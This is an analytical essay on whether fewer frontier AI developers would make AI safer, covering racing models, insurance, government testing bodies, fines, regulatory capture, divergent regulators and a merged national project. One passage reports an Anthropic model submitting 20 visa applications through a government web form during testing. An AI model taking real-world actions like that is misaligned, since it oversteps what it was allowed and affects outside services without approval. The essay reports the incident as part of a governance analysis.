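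The relevant number of companies is also larger than three. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only American developers slowed down, they would have to stop doing so within about a year or let Chinese developers catch up. In July the Future of Life Institute noted that every leading company supported a pause only if companies in several countries stopped together, and that none had promised to go first. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small exception.

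Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement to delay products can harm customers even if its purpose is safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also proposes giving outside evaluators roughly an employee's access inside each company, which would make cheating harder to hide, and Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally.

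A capability limit might increase the number of frontier developers. If the leaders stopped at an agreed level, developers a few months behind would catch up and would also have to join the agreement. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so it is at least not presenting its limits as a reason to have fewer developers.

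Insurance could create some of the same shared interests without an agreement on speed. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its members, to cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. Each member would then lose money when another had an accident, giving it a reason to inspect the others, much as nuclear operators do through INPO. He doubts this will happen unless governments require the insurance.

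### Three close rivals or ten uneven ones

The differences between AI developers seem to result more from leadership than from size. Rivalry affects all the leading companies, so it better explains why they have all weakened their promises than why their scores differ. However, the index covers only nine companies, too few to separate these causes statistically.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues implies that three evenly matched developers can be more dangerous than ten uneven ones. When teams know each other's capabilities, only the first team's lead over the second matters. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead among three teams chooses a safety level of 0.1, while a leader that is 0.6 ahead among ten chooses 0.6. More teams raise the danger in this version only because randomly drawn capabilities tend to be closer together when there are more of them. With μ = 2, the average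 lead is 0.5 among three teams and 0.18 among ten.

Incompatible rules would mostly remove developers some way behind the frontier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models would still be roughly tied if Mistral closed. By this reasoning, losing the smaller developers would not make the leaders more careful. Losing one of the two leaders might, but compliance costs are very unlikely to drive either out.

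However, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is a poor description of AI in 2026. Several developers already have systems capable of serious harm, and each additional developer adds to the chance of a disaster. If ten developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be 9.6 percent, compared with 3 percent for three such developers. Three close rivals would be as dangerous as those ten only if racing raised each one's risk to about 3.3 percent. Nobody has measured whether rivalry at the frontier has an effect that large.

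## What fewer developers would mean for government oversight

Nobody knows whether a smaller group of developers would voluntarily be more careful, so a good deal depends on whether governments could make them. Oversight leverage is a government's practical ability to learn what a developer is doing and make it change course. It requires information about the developer's activities, the expertise to judge them, a penalty the developer would rather avoid, and a way to manage without the developer's products if it won't comply.

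With fewer developers to oversee, officials can study each one more closely. The remaining developers will probably be richer, so they can pay larger fines and damages. But governments and the public will depend more on each of them, which can undo these advantages.

Suppose a regulator believes that suspending a model would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. If there are ten similar developers, customers might switch at a cost of $200 million, so the threat of suspension is credible. If there are only two, and the other has no spare computing power, the suspension might cost customers $5 billion, which is more than the harm it would prevent. The developer knows this too, so it has little reason to fear suspension, even if the regulator knows a great deal about its model.

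### Fewer sites to inspect

Frontier training is hard to hide because it requires enormous data centres and scarce chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that governments could therefore concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where each export-controlled dual-use good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

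Under his proposal, developers would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval. Auditors would look for secret training runs, for example by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This check wouldn't show the auditor what the chip is computing. Developers that refused to take part couldn't accumulate the chips they need.

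Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power, and he concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. This has partly happened, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which he describes as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny.

Checks on data centres also reveal little about what a finished model does. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The government seems to have learned about the May application only when the company called about five months later, even though the form was on the government's own website.

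Banking offers better evidence that supervisors watch a few large firms more closely. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank supervises the banks in its own district, so a bank that ranks among the largest in one district might be mid-ranked in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks across districts and finds that supervisors spent more time on those near the top of their district. These closely watched banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

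If AI supervisors worked like bank examiners, they would know more and understand it better with fewer developers to oversee. But bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records.

### What governments could see and compel in 2026

Three public bodies do most of the government testing and supervision of frontier models in the US and Europe. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration renamed it in 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

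| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with five developers | The Commission can demand documents and access |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |

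CAISI has agreements with five companies, which CSIS lists as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the agency test models for dangerous abilities before release. Reaching five agreements is much easier than reaching fifty, and these five cover most frontier development in the United States. But if one of the companies stopped cooperating, the agency might no longer be able to examine a large part of that development.

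The White House briefly considered a stronger system after Anthropic gave a few organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and a senior adviser spoke of an executive order requiring such models to be "proven safe" before release. But the order Trump signed in June, Executive Order 14409, made participation voluntary.

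The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Security agencies build a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money.

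Outsiders know little about the tests. In August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials had settled the details but had not said what they would measure or how they would report results. More than a month later, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

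CAISSI is also short of money and independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. That would pay for 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each, with nothing left for computing power. The agency lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days of being hired, and it has stopped publishing its research.

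Officials at the US AI testing agency have begun reporting informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials will move there. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politicians will alter or suppress the agency's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

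American demands on developers have become firmer in tone. In September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, said that reporting and correcting incidents was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the officials didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

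The UK AI Security Institute has tested many leading models before release, but it has no legal power to make developers submit them. It may also have to wait for another government's permission. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, because they are American companies, to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

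The EU has by far the strongest legal position, but the Commission's powers date only from August 2026 and mainly concern models that developers put on the EU market. The Commission has a weaker claim to authority over models that developers use only internally or release only to selected American organisations.

### Fines, damages and rescues

A large developer can pay for more of the harm it causes than a small one can, so the threat of damages should give it more reason to be careful, at least about accidents it could afford to pay for. Fines work this way only if they increase with the company's size. New York's frontier law sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half hour. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $1.5 billion.

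Governments may also hesitate to severely penalize a company that many others depend on. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failing to prevent Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. It paid $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks' pre-tax profit, and the US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if the bank reformed. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, *Too Big to Jail*, found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges, partly because the officials feared the effect on the financial system.

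Investors may also charge less interest to a bank they expect the government to rescue, which rewards it for being too big to fail. The Government Accountability Office (2014), in *Large Bank Holding Companies*, tested this with 42 statistical models of borrowing costs. Large banks had lower costs than smaller ones of similar risk in all 42 models for 2008 and 2009, but higher costs in more than half of them for 2011 to 2013. The advantage evidently existed during the crisis, and it may have shrunk because of new rules or because markets had calmed down.

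Regulators have found penalties that work on very large banks. In 2018, the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets after the bank opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Existing customers kept their accounts, so the Federal Reserve could maintain the cap until 2025 without causing a panic. An AI regulator could similarly bar a careless developer from training a larger model while letting customers keep using the current one.

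The failure of a frontier developer could hurt lenders, data-centre builders and the businesses that use its models, even though frontier developers don't hold people's savings. A company that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to avoid risk, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard". In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, but later withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that the others would replace any that failed. That argument would be much less convincing if the country had only two such companies.

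The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is now testing how far an existing law applies to the largest developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands, so it may learn things that the companies would not have volunteered.

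Such an investigation is manageable with only two main targets, but the FTC has not yet imposed a penalty on either company. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which has a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies. He therefore helps lead both an investigation of these companies and a partnership with them.

### When the government is a customer

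A government that uses a developer's models can withhold its business from the developer, but it can also lose access to the models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

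In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

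The department could take such a hard line because it had other suppliers. Even so, agencies that relied on Claude had up to six months to replace it, which suggests that switching was difficult. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government would have had to accept its terms or use the law to force it to comply.

The dispute also shows that government leverage over developers does not necessarily make AI safer. The government was pressing Anthropic to remove restrictions, and the company's ability to refuse protected limits that many people would want to keep. Having several developers gave the government an alternative, but it also meant that a rival could accept terms Anthropic had rejected.

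### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic explanation. A rule that favours an industry may be worth millions to each company in it but cost each member of the public only a few dollars. The companies therefore have a much stronger reason to organise than the public does, and a few companies can organise more easily than many.

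Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because heavy trucks took their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher in states where farmers had more trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances, because trucks threatened them less on those routes. The pattern fits his theory, although a legislature that listened to its voters might also have set higher limits where farmers had more trucks.

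*What Drives Deregulation?* (Kroszner and Strahan, 1999) found a similar pattern in state laws that restricted bank branches. States where small banks held a larger share of assets kept the restrictions longer. Small banks were numerous, so an industry doesn't need to be concentrated to influence its regulators. Breaking up a few large developers might change which companies had influence without reducing it.

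Concentration creates a more specific danger if an agency depends on a few companies for its income. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, provided 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A 2011 Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency had not forced it to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of the states' schemes, so with only three developers, each might supply a third of the money. Legislatures could avoid most of the problem by setting the agency's budget in advance, regardless of who pays.

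Developers can weaken a small agency by hiring its staff. If CAISSI has 20 specialists and a developer hires four of them, the agency loses a fifth of its specialists. Agencies may also go easy on companies that could later hire their staff, but evidence from banking fits poorly with the idea that regulators earn private jobs through leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more American bank regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring them for their knowledge of complicated rules.

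The AI industry has sought political influence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Google, SpaceX and Meta sponsored the launch of a government AI tool on the day of the September accord. The FTC still subpoenaed OpenAI, so the donation has not fully protected the company. The White House's control over CAISSI is a separate problem, because an agency can lose its independence to politicians even if no company has captured it.

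### When several regulators supervise the same firm

If regulatory regimes differ, companies may look for the most lenient one. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its bank's legal form and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act.

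A bank that changes regulators may differ from others in many ways, so such cases don't show how much the regulator matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a better test. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered American banks, on a schedule that the law largely fixes in advance. They apply the same rules and give each bank a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Comparing the same bank's ratings under the two sets of examiners rules out the possibility that one set inspected worse banks.

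Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks when federal examiners were in charge. In states whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the money the government had lent them during the financial crisis. This comparison between states is weaker evidence than the others because the states may have differed in other ways too.

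Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and that some states had fewer resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient to get jobs at the banks. Even honest regulators can therefore apply the same law quite differently. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois impose many of the same duties but differ on points such as deadlines for reporting incidents and outside audits. Enforcement could widen those differences, because California is home to most American frontier developers and may worry more about driving them away.

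An AI developer can't change regulators as Countrywide did, because the frontier laws apply wherever it sells. But when testing is voluntary, the developer can choose which government institutes test its models and when, so the government that is most lenient or asks the fewest questions could end up with the best access.

On the other hand, several regulators are harder to capture than one. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) sets out the theory. A regulator that knows everything about a company can do it a large favour by withholding information. If two regulators each know only part of the truth, neither can do as large a favour, and neither can be sure what the other will reveal. The bank examinations worked somewhat like this, because a lenient state examiner knew that a federal one would inspect the same bank next.

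Regulatory divergence can therefore improve oversight even though it raises costs. When CAISI stopped publishing, British testers could still report on American models, and California could still require incident reports. This protection depends on each regulator having its own access, and the White House would weaken that access by making the British wait. Governments could keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the duplication by agreeing on common forms and tests while leaving each regulator free to investigate and publish.

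### One national project

Some proposals would merge the leading developers into a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot, expand gradually, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

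Belfield expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, so he compares the partnership with projects run by big technology companies or by one country. He thinks it could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than either. It could train its models at a few heavily guarded sites, where they would be harder to steal, and its members would not have to race each other. Governments would also have inside knowledge of the work, so they would not have to rely on voluntary disclosures.

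*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. A president who wanted to use AI against political opponents would currently need help from companies that can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Defense Department. With one project, the president might control the country's only frontier models. If a private company owned them instead, its chief executive might have more power than the officials meant to supervise the company.

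A merger might not end the race either. American developers would stop competing with each other, but China might compete harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would easily notice a Manhattan Project for AI, which would push them to speed up their own work or sabotage the project.

A single state project would also have trouble supervising itself. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave the regulatory work to a new agency. An AI project would need a separate regulator from the start, but fines would have little effect on the government, and nobody else could supply the models if the regulator shut the project down.

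Belfield's allied version eases this problem somewhat, because several governments would have people inside the project and could object to misuse. How much they could achieve would depend on who held the chips and the model weights. If both were in the United States, the allies could complain or leave, but they would have no frontier model of their own.
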